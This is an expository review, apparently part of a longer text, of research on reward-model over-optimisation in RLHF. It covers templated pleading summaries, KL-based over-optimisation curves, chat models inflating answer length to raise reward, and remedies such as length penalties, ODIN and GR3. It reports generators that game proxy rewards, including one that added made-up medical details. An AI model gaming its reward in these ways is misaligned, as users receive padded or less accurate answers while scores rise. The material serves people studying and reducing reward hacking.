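The appendix includes summaries from a generator whose KL divergence from its starting model had reached 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, that is 5.2 nats per token, so each chosen token is on average about 180 times as probable as it was at the start. At 19 nats, the factor is only 1.5.

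Nearly all of these summaries follow one template. Someone "stubbornly" puts something off "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", with bad effects on two areas of life, and the writer swears and begs for help. The summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Many summaries end in "pls halp". The summary of a post by someone who had lost their job a year earlier adds medical reasons that the reference doesn't mention.

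Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the gist of the posts. A BLEURT-trained translation model, by contrast, produced the same hotel review for hundreds of unrelated sentences. The summaries' template varies with the input, perhaps because the reward model's score does depend on the content. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, and the reward models scored the original higher at least 93% of the time.

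Pleas for help may have earned a high reward because about 60% of the training posts came from forums on relationships and relationship advice, and many of these posts end with a request for advice. The researchers tested their reward models on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. When they added the irrelevant question "What should I do?" to a reference summary, the smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher 66% of the time, and the larger one did so 25% of the time. The generator that wrote the garbled summaries was trained with a smaller reward model from an earlier version, so the same weakness is a plausible cause of its pleas.

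### ROUGE and the reward model as selectors

Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward models with ROUGE. They first measured how often each one matched a labeller's choice of the better of two summaries from the same generator.

| Generator of both summaries | Second labeller | Larger reward model | ROUGE | Longer summary wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, imitation, 1.3 billion | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
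| Reddit, imitation, 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, preference-trained, 6.7 billion | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| News, imitation, 6.7 billion | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The reward model agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with one another, even on news, which was not in its training data. ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences somewhat better than chance for summaries from imitation-trained models, but no better than chance for those from the preference-trained model. On news, choosing the longer summary matched the labellers more often than ROUGE did.

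The researchers also used the two measures to select summaries, to see how the measures behave under optimisation. Best-of-$n$ selection generates $n$ outputs for the same input and keeps the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but the selected outputs follow a different distribution from the generator's ordinary outputs, and the KL divergence between the two distributions has a simple formula.

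Let $u$ be the share of the generator's possible outputs that score below a given text. The text wins if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning texts gives

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 64 samples this is 3.2 nats, and for 2,048 it is 6.6.

Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE and three reward models to pick the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model, then asked labellers to judge the summaries selected. With ROUGE, quality peaked with fewer candidates and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, even though ROUGE was given a human-written reference for every post, which a reward model doesn't need. The candidates were the same and only the score differed, whereas in earlier work on ROUGE-trained summarisers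 the training method and the share of imitation could also affect the outcome.

The reward model was therefore a better target than ROUGE, although optimising for either eventually reduced quality. Labellers found summaries from best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning similar in quality when average reward was equal, but reinforcement learning had moved the generator further from its starting point.

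### The over-optimisation curve

Collecting enough human comparisons to trace such a rise and fall in detail is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, 90,000 of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

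With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods. A score of zero is the starting model's average, and one unit is a standard deviation of gold scores. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to $n$ = 60,000, which makes the good fit more convincing. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

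To read the best-of-n curve, take the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Samples $n$ | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, or about 150 samples. Beyond that, more samples make the selected answer worse on average, and the best of 60,000 is worse than the best of 10. If a better reward model halved $\beta$, the peak would move to $d = 4$ and the maximum score would double. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million samples per question, so over-optimisation would not occur in practice.

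For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times its peak divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect very different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

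Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant across proxy sizes while $\beta$ fell smoothly. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger generator gained less from the training, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's.

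Gao and colleagues suggest separate causes for the two constants. Random noise in a proxy's scores makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's, as in the previous section's simple model of quality plus error. If the noise is well behaved, the gold score still rises, so such noise can't explain the decline described by the $\beta$ term. They attribute that decline mainly to texts outside the proxy's training data, where features that used to signal quality no longer do.

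Gao and colleagues found the KL penalty less useful than one might expect from the 2020 experiment. A stronger penalty stopped the generator earlier, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same as without a penalty. In this experiment, developers could have got the same protection by ending the training sooner. They caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

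The curve also gives an estimate of what retraining the reward model is worth. If developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and every stage follows the same curve, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The gain over a single stage is $\beta d \log k$. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail at some point, since it implies that ever shorter stages would bring unlimited improvement.

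### Limits of a simulated judge

A simulated judge, or gold model, can score millions of texts consistently, so researchers can measure how a proxy trained on its labels fails to match it. This comparison can't reveal errors in the gold model itself. If the gold model favoured copied sentences, as the labellers did in 2019, a generator that copied everything would get an excellent gold score. Gao and colleagues name this gap between the labels and what people really want as the main limitation of their work.

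One of their examples shows the problem on a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples according to a small proxy is "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is about a tornado and has a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is about a pothole and has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. Scores on single questions are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions.

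The gold and proxy models also belong to the same family of networks and may share errors that people don't make. If they do, quality as judged by people could start to fall sooner than in the simulation. The 2020 experiment with human labellers confirms the rise and fall but doesn't establish the exact formula.

### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the curve on methods that train a generator directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the outputs. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted its judgements with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the data support a rise and fall in judged quality more strongly than they support either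 formula.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), a theoretical study of best-of-n selection, cites a proof that the method over-optimises at large $n$ if the reward model's error stays fixed. The proof is consistent with the downward turn in the measured curves.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) casts doubt on KL divergence as a general warning sign. The experiments trained Pythia models, which are open language models, with an objective that rewards varied output instead of penalising distance from the starting model. At similar KL divergences, the model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely, while those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not collapse immediately. Training with a KL penalty remained stable even at a higher learning rate. The penalty may therefore do more than stop training early, at least compared with an objective this fragile.

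The most recent test, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It combines the number $M$ of comparisons and the KL budget $K$ in one law, in which performance is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and holds for both best-of-n selection and a method that reweights the generator's probabilities. Performance at first grows with the square root of the KL budget, as the linear term in Gao and colleagues' curves also implies. Once the budget exceeds a limit set by the amount of data, the formula gives a plateau, whereas the 2022 curves turn down. More data raises the plateau only slowly, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 12%. The judge is again a reward model, so the law describes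 how quickly a proxy can learn that model's preferences, whether or not people share them.

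## Chat models that gain reward by writing longer answers

The preference-trained summarisers wrote near the upper end of a length range that their developers had fixed. Chat answers have no such range, and chat models trained on a reward model often write longer and longer ones. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this growth on three datasets and found that length accounted for most of the gain in reward on two of them. Reward models have improved since then, but in a 2026 experiment ordinary training still doubled the length of a model's answers.

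### From preferences to longer answers

Singhal and colleagues used three collections of paired answers. In WebGPT, people chose between two answers to a general question. Stack contains answers from the technical forum StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", so no person made the choice. For each collection, the researchers trained a reward model, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train a generator that had already learned by imitation. All the models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Meta's language model.

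| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs that the reward model ranks correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The longer answer wins only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores follow length closely. The loss function shows how both can be true. Suppose a reward model could detect nothing about two answers except which one is longer. With $p$ for the share of pairs in which the longer answer is preferred, the loss is lowest when the longer answer scores higher by

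$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This bonus is 0.23 points for WebGPT and 0.54 for RLCD. It is small, but the scores would depend only on length. How closely real scores follow length therefore depends on what else the reward model has learned. On WebGPT it had learned little else, as it ranked only six percentage points more pairs correctly than the rule "choose the longer answer" would.

To see how the bias arises, Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from them. When the difference was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, whether the model's choice was correct or mistaken. The researchers suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is the better one, has too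 much influence on the reward model.

When longer answers earn more reward, a generator can raise its reward by stopping later. For example, if a generator ends its answer at each full stop with probability 1/4, its average answer has four sentences. If long samples score above the baseline, the policy gradient makes every choice in them more probable, including each choice to continue. Once the probability of stopping falls to 1/8, the average answer has eight sentences. This change raises the reward on every question and doesn't depend on what the question is about.

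The KL penalty hardly discourages longer answers. Lowering the probability of stopping from 1/4 to 1/8 adds 0.048 nats of divergence at each full stop, or 0.39 nats over eight sentences. With the penalty strength of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, this subtracts about 0.015 from the reward, while the average reward in their experiments rose by more than 0.8. A real generator must also produce the content of the extra sentences, which may add more divergence than the decision to continue.

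Answers also got longer without a separate reward model. DPO, which trains the generator directly on preference data, increased average length on all three datasets, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

Whether a reward model favors longer answers depends on the kind of preferences it is trained on. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on judgements of which answer was less harmful. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and a generator trained on it did not write longer answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so the generator could score well without writing more.

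### How much of the reward came from length

A higher average reward can come from writing more long answers or from writing better answers of a given length. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. With $n_b$ for the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ for the total number, and $\bar r_b$ for the average reward in a bin, the gain that length doesn't explain is

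$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\right)$$

Suppose a generator writes 80 short answers with a reward of 0 each and 20 long ones with a reward of 1 each. After training, it writes 20 short answers with a reward of 0.1 each and 80 long ones with a reward of 1.1 each. The average reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, but within each length bin it has risen by only 0.1. About 14% of the gain comes from answers that the reward model scores higher at the same length, and the rest comes from the shift to long answers.

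| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, perhaps partly because the software stopped answers at about 256 tokens. Stack answers already averaged 203 tokens before training, so the generator had little room to lengthen them, and after training the average was at the limit.

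The WebGPT and Stack figures also rest on few direct comparisons, because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together on WebGPT. The overall pattern held, with the share at equal length now 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. But these figures only divide up the reward and don't measure whether the longer answers were better. If they were, the reward model would have been right to score them higher.

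### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues next removed the reward model altogether and rewarded the generator only for coming close to a target length. With $\ell$ for the length of the answer and $L$ for the target, the reward was

$$1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A simpler comparison sampled eight answers from the generator before reinforcement learning and kept the longest.

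The comparison used AlpacaFarm, a program in which OpenAI language models choose between two answers in place of human raters. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and how often the simulated raters preferred the answers to the ones the generator gave before training, over 500 questions per dataset.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
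| Trained on length | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Trained on length, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight, no training | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

The length reward did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets, although it doesn't depend on the question or the content of the answer. The simulated raters may simply prefer long answers. On Stack, that preference could fully explain the result, because even the longest of eight answers from an untrained generator did nearly as well as answers from the trained generators.

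It doesn't fit the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the generator trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won more often than it lost. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty raised the average to 163 tokens but removed almost all of the advantage. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, because repetitive text is improbable under the starting model. The generator may then reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, a reward for length can produce some useful content when another part of the objective blocks the easiest ways to fill space.

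### Attempts to hold length down

Singhal and colleagues changed the training in several ways to stop answers from growing longer. In the generator's training, they tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the reward by its recent mean and spread, subtracted a length penalty from it, or replaced samples above a length limit with others from the same batch.

The researchers also changed the preference data. In one version, they removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference. In another, they added pairs in which the "rejected" answer was a good answer to a different question, to teach the reward model that relevance matters. The percentages in the table show how often the simulated raters preferred each version's answers to those from ordinary training, so 50% means a tie. A dash marks a version without a usable result, in most cases because the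 reward did not rise during training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Rescaled reward | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Long samples replaced | 127 tokens, 48% | – | – |
| Balanced preference pairs | – | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
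| Mismatched answers added | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |

No change worked on every dataset. The stronger KL penalty halved the length on WebGPT but had almost no effect on the other two.

Balancing the preference pairs by length removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT, but the reward model then ranked only 52.6% of pairs correctly, barely above chance. Without the length signal, it had learned almost nothing from these preferences. On RLCD, balancing reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, so something other than the imbalance in the pairs must have led the reward model to favor longer answers.

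On Stack the correlation disappeared, but the reward model still ranked 62% of pairs correctly. The generator trained with this reward model wrote shorter answers than it had before training, and the simulated raters preferred them to the 257-token answers from ordinary training.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

These experiments used small models from early 2023 and reward models that are weak by current standards. Newer preference data still favour longer answers, though to varying degrees. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers are slightly longer on average, but that length alone cannot separate them from rejected ones. The French government collects votes on chatbot answers through a public comparison site, and its report, *compar:IA* (2026), lists length among the superficial cues that hurried voters may rely on, but does not measure the effect.

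In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its scores on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, correlated with answer length at 0.533. Yet the preferred examples in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the question). The researchers conclude that training with the usual objective can produce a preference for length even when the data don't explicitly favour it. However, a few very long rejected answers could have raised the rejected average even if the longer answer was preferred in most pairs.

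A correlation between length and score across different questions can also overstate the incentive to write more. Questions that need long answers may tend to get high scores, but the generator has no control over which questions it gets. The incentive during training depends on whether longer answers to the same question score higher.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the rank correlation between reward and length across the answers in RewardBench2, another test set. It was 0.611 for an older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and 0.267 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading recent reward model. Among 64 answers to the same question, the average absolute correlation over five reward models was only 0.10. The figures of 0.55 to 0.72 from 2023 also compare answers to the same question, so the newer reward models seem to favor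 length much less, although the questions and generators differ.

Even so, answers can grow considerably. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 chat models on the same Skywork reward model, using GRPO and questions from a public chatbot comparison site. They compared ordinary training with a version that scales down an answer's reward as its length grows relative to other answers to the same question. The table gives scores and average answer lengths on two benchmarks of chat quality.

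| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 66.6 (1,139 tokens) | 40.1 (737 tokens) |
| 4 billion, ordinary training | 85.8 (2,374 tokens) | 33.9 (1,993 tokens) |
| 4 billion, length-controlled | 85.9 (1,377 tokens) | 44.1 (859 tokens) |
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 77.2 (1,171 tokens) | 50.2 (778 tokens) |
| 8 billion, ordinary training | 90.6 (2,343 tokens) | 53.5 (1,670 tokens) |
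| 8 billion, length-controlled | 92.8 (1,178 tokens) | 55.8 (765 tokens) |

Ordinary training lengthened the larger model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and they kept growing throughout the run. Even a fairly weak preference for length in the reward model can therefore have a large effect. The generator samples many answers to each question, and training can reinforce a small but consistent advantage thousands of times.

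### Useful length and padding

Longer answers are not necessarily padded. Li, Cheng and colleagues point out that annotators are told to prefer informative answers, which tend to be longer. In an example from Singhal and colleagues, the generator at first wrongly answers a multiple-choice question about magnets with "paper cups and plastic cups". After training, it correctly chooses iron nails and aluminium nails and gives reasons.

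Another example reads more like padding. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the generator gives one sentence about muscle memory before training. After training, it adds pain, safety, medical conditions and medication. It ends off topic, saying that the matter is one of choice and comfort rather than any physical limit that stops people from getting up.

Better evidence comes from comparing versions of the same generator. If the extra length is useful, a version that writes less should do worse. Ordinary training on WebGPT produced answers of 230 tokens, and training with the rescaled reward produced answers of 128. Simulated raters still chose the shorter answers 49% of the time, so the extra hundred or so tokens per answer brought no measurable benefit.

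The Qwen3 results are stronger. The length-controlled and ordinary versions used the same starting model, reward model and questions. In all four comparisons, the length-controlled versions scored at least as high, with answers roughly half as long, so most of the additional text was not needed for the gain in score. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 during ordinary training. Li, Lou and colleagues cite a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, and such a correction could explain part of the fall.

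The length-controlled answers grew early in training and later shrank without a drop in reward. Some of the early growth may have helped the model find better answers, and later training removed text that the answers didn't need.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models directly, using school mathematics, where correctness doesn't depend on length. For each problem they collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (averaging 171 words), and a longer version of the correct answer (averaging 477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the shorter or longer version.

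The DeBERTa reward model did no better than chance on the normal versions but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was longer, so it was rewarding length rather than correctness. Several newer reward models instead sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length.

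The Skywork model that rewarded Qwen3's increasingly long answers is one of these newer models. So a reward model can penalise padded mathematics and still favour longer chat answers, perhaps because text that restates a calculation looks different from text that covers more aspects of an open question. Testing a reward model only on mathematics can't show that it is safe to use for chat.

For open questions, a more direct approach is to check which qualities are better in preferred answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) did this for clinical cases and found that preferred answers were systematically longer but often no better on the qualities that matter for safety. Models that won more comparisons tended to give answers that scored lower on those qualities. A generator trained with such preferences as its reward could gain reward by writing longer answers while its advice became less safe.

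Agreement among raters doesn't prove that their ratings reflect quality either. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgmentBench*, a study of how lawyers judge legal work, that raters can agree because they all respond to the same surface feature.

A large part of the growth in length is therefore gaming, but not all of it. The evidence that shorter answers are as good comes from language models acting as judges. Such judges have often favoured longer answers, so the evidence is more convincing when they don't. Human readers could still value details that these judges overlook.

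### Longer answers from loss normalisation

Answers can also get longer when the reward is accurate. Developers train reasoning models on mathematics problems with a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A long wrong answer earns no more than a short one, so padding gains nothing. Yet the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in 2025, grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign of improving reasoning.

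Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another possible cause in GRPO's formula. With $A$ for an answer's advantage, its reward relative to the average for its question, GRPO divides the answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens, $\ell$, so each token receives a weight of

$$\frac{A}{\ell}$$

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Because the update divides by answer length, it pushes down each token of the short answer with a weight of 0.01 and each token of the long one with a weight of only 0.001. Over many updates, long wrong answers become more likely relative to short ones. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger push upward.

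Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They tested it on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. With both methods, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose, which suggests that some of the growth helped the model to solve problems. After the rise in reward slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter on five mathematics benchmarks, without a loss of accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length normalisation.

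Other papers support this mechanism but differ on how large its effect is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias and finds that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers writes more than one trained on correct answers alone. *R²PO* (2026) tested a model on 100 school mathematics problems after 100 steps of GRPO. Its wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while its correct ones had stayed at 212.

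*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias minor in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within a step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that weights whole answers instead of single tokens. The bias tends to lengthen answers while the model fails often and to shorten them once it mostly succeeds.

The two causes of growth can occur together. Liu and colleagues examined five public PPO packages and found that all of them divide by answer length, although the PPO formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division does no harm. One of the packages is TRL, which Singhal and colleagues had used, so the division may have contributed to their results.

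The division by length can't have been the main cause of the longer answers. With the same software, the generator trained on harmlessness did not write longer answers, and the average answer from the one trained on balanced Stack preferences fell from 203 tokens to 148. Li, Lou and colleagues' formula for GRPO doesn't include the division by length, so unless their software departs from the formula, the doubling of Qwen3's answers must have come from the reward.

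## Attempts to stop rewards from paying for length

The most direct remedy for length exploitation is a penalty on every token the generator produces. Developers have also changed reward models so that their scores depend less on length, changed the rule that turns scores into updates, recalibrated the reward during training, and corrected for length when comparing finished models. Most of these remedies shorten answers, but it is harder to show that the shorter answers are as good, or that training hasn't taught the generator another way to raise its score.

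### A charge per token

With $r$ for the reward model's score, $\ell$ for the number of tokens and $\lambda$ for the charge per 100 tokens, the generator's reward becomes

$$r - \lambda\,\frac{\ell}{100}$$

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a question about descaling a kettle. The first is padded, the second gives all the steps, and the third leaves out the rinsing.

| Answer | Tokens | Score, no charge | Charge of 1.5 | Charge of 3 |
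|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 400 | 14 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Complete | 200 | 12 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Incomplete | 60 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.2 |

The complete answer scores highest only if the length penalty is between 1 and about 2.1. With no penalty, the padded answer scores highest, and with a penalty of 3, the incomplete answer does.

The range of length penalties that works depends on the question. Suppose a harder question needs 600 tokens for a complete answer, also worth 12 points, while an incomplete answer of 200 tokens is worth 9. The incomplete answer scores higher at any penalty above 0.75 points per 100 tokens, so no single penalty gives the right result for both questions.

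GRPO can make a fixed penalty on length riskier because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all the answers to a question are about equally bad, most of the difference between their rewards comes from the penalty, and the division magnifies that difference. The generator then learns to be brief whether or not it answers the question. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried penalties of different strengths, length fell quickly and the task reward declined every time.

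### Corrections inside the reward model

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two output layers, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of the two scores to human choices, while pushing the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then train the generator on the quality score alone.

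*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 published remedies for biased rewards, including ODIN. It reports that ODIN brought the quality score's correlation with length close to zero, and that generators trained with ODIN did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model when their answers were equally long.

Two later teams found no clear advantage for ODIN. In one comparison on WebGPT questions, a judge preferred the ODIN-trained generator's answers 28% of the time and the ordinary generator's 31% of the time, but ODIN's answers were a fifth shorter, so a near tie could count as a success. In the other comparison, ODIN had the lower win rate, 12.2% against 19.0%. The model's win rate before reinforcement learning was 17.0%, so the ODIN training may have failed.

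Discarding the length score also loses useful information, since some questions need long answers. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues found that separating out length in this way more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer. Bu and colleagues instead kept the length score and had the reward model learn how much weight to give it for each question. The resulting answers were shorter than those from ordinary training (228 tokens against 261), and a GPT-4o judge preferred them by 37% to 28%. These results come from a single training run.

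ODIN removes only the linear correlation between reward and length, so a reward model could still favour medium-length answers over both short and long ones. Li, Cheng and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the difference in length between two answers from the reward model's internal representation of them, and they penalise the reward model when that prediction is easy. They report less bias and better chat models, but Lamparth and colleagues object that the tests don't separate the effect of removing bias from that of other improvements.

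Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, a vector $h$, from which its last layer computes the score. The researchers average the vectors of long correct answers and of short correct answers to the same mathematics problems. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They then remove the part of every answer's vector that lies along it:

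$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\, p$$

If the last layer computes the score as $w \cdot h$, the correction subtracts $(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$ from it. When a reward model favours verbosity, $w \cdot p$ is positive and the correction lowers the scores of verbose answers. When the model penalises verbosity, as several recent ones do in mathematics, $w \cdot p$ is negative and the correction raises those scores.

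On school mathematics, the correction narrowed the accuracy gap between long and short correct answers without lowering accuracy on the short ones. It did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the style of particular language models, probably because no single direction represents either bias.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested how corrected reward models choose between answers. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers per question, and five reward models each picked the best. The researchers compared the correction by Fein and colleagues with post-hoc reward calibration, a method proposed by Huang and colleagues that fits a curve to reward scores at different lengths and subtracts it. The table shows length-adjusted win rates for each reward model's corrected choices against its uncorrected ones.

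| | DeBERTa | Allen AI, 8B | Skywork Llama, 8B | Skywork Qwen, 8B | Skywork Qwen, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, direction removed | 54.4% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Win rate, curve subtracted | 50.4% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 51.2% |
| Maths accuracy, uncorrected | 32.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Maths accuracy, direction removed | 36.4% | 71.3% | 68.5% | 71.9% | 65.7% |
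| Maths accuracy, curve subtracted | 32.3% | 67.9% | 68.3% | 71.3% | 66.2% |

Subtracting the curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled the answers to all the chat questions. But selection only compares answers to the same question, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the reward models the sign also reversed, so they now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards.

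Removing the direction gave better results for four of the five reward models, though three of those gains were under two points. The two papers share authors, and the researchers did not tune the competing method to each reward model, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Changes to the training rule

Another option is to leave the reward model alone and change how training uses its scores. Li, Lou and colleagues call their method group relative reward rescaling, or GR3. Instead of subtracting a charge, it multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. With $\ell$ for the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ for the average length of the sampled answers to the same question:

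$$r' = r \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.33. An answer of average length then keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. If both have a reward of 0.9, the longer one scores 0.135 lower. If both have a reward of 0.1, the difference is only 0.015, so a bad answer gains little by being short. The penalty depends on length relative to other answers to the same question, so answers can be longer when the question requires it without losing more reward.

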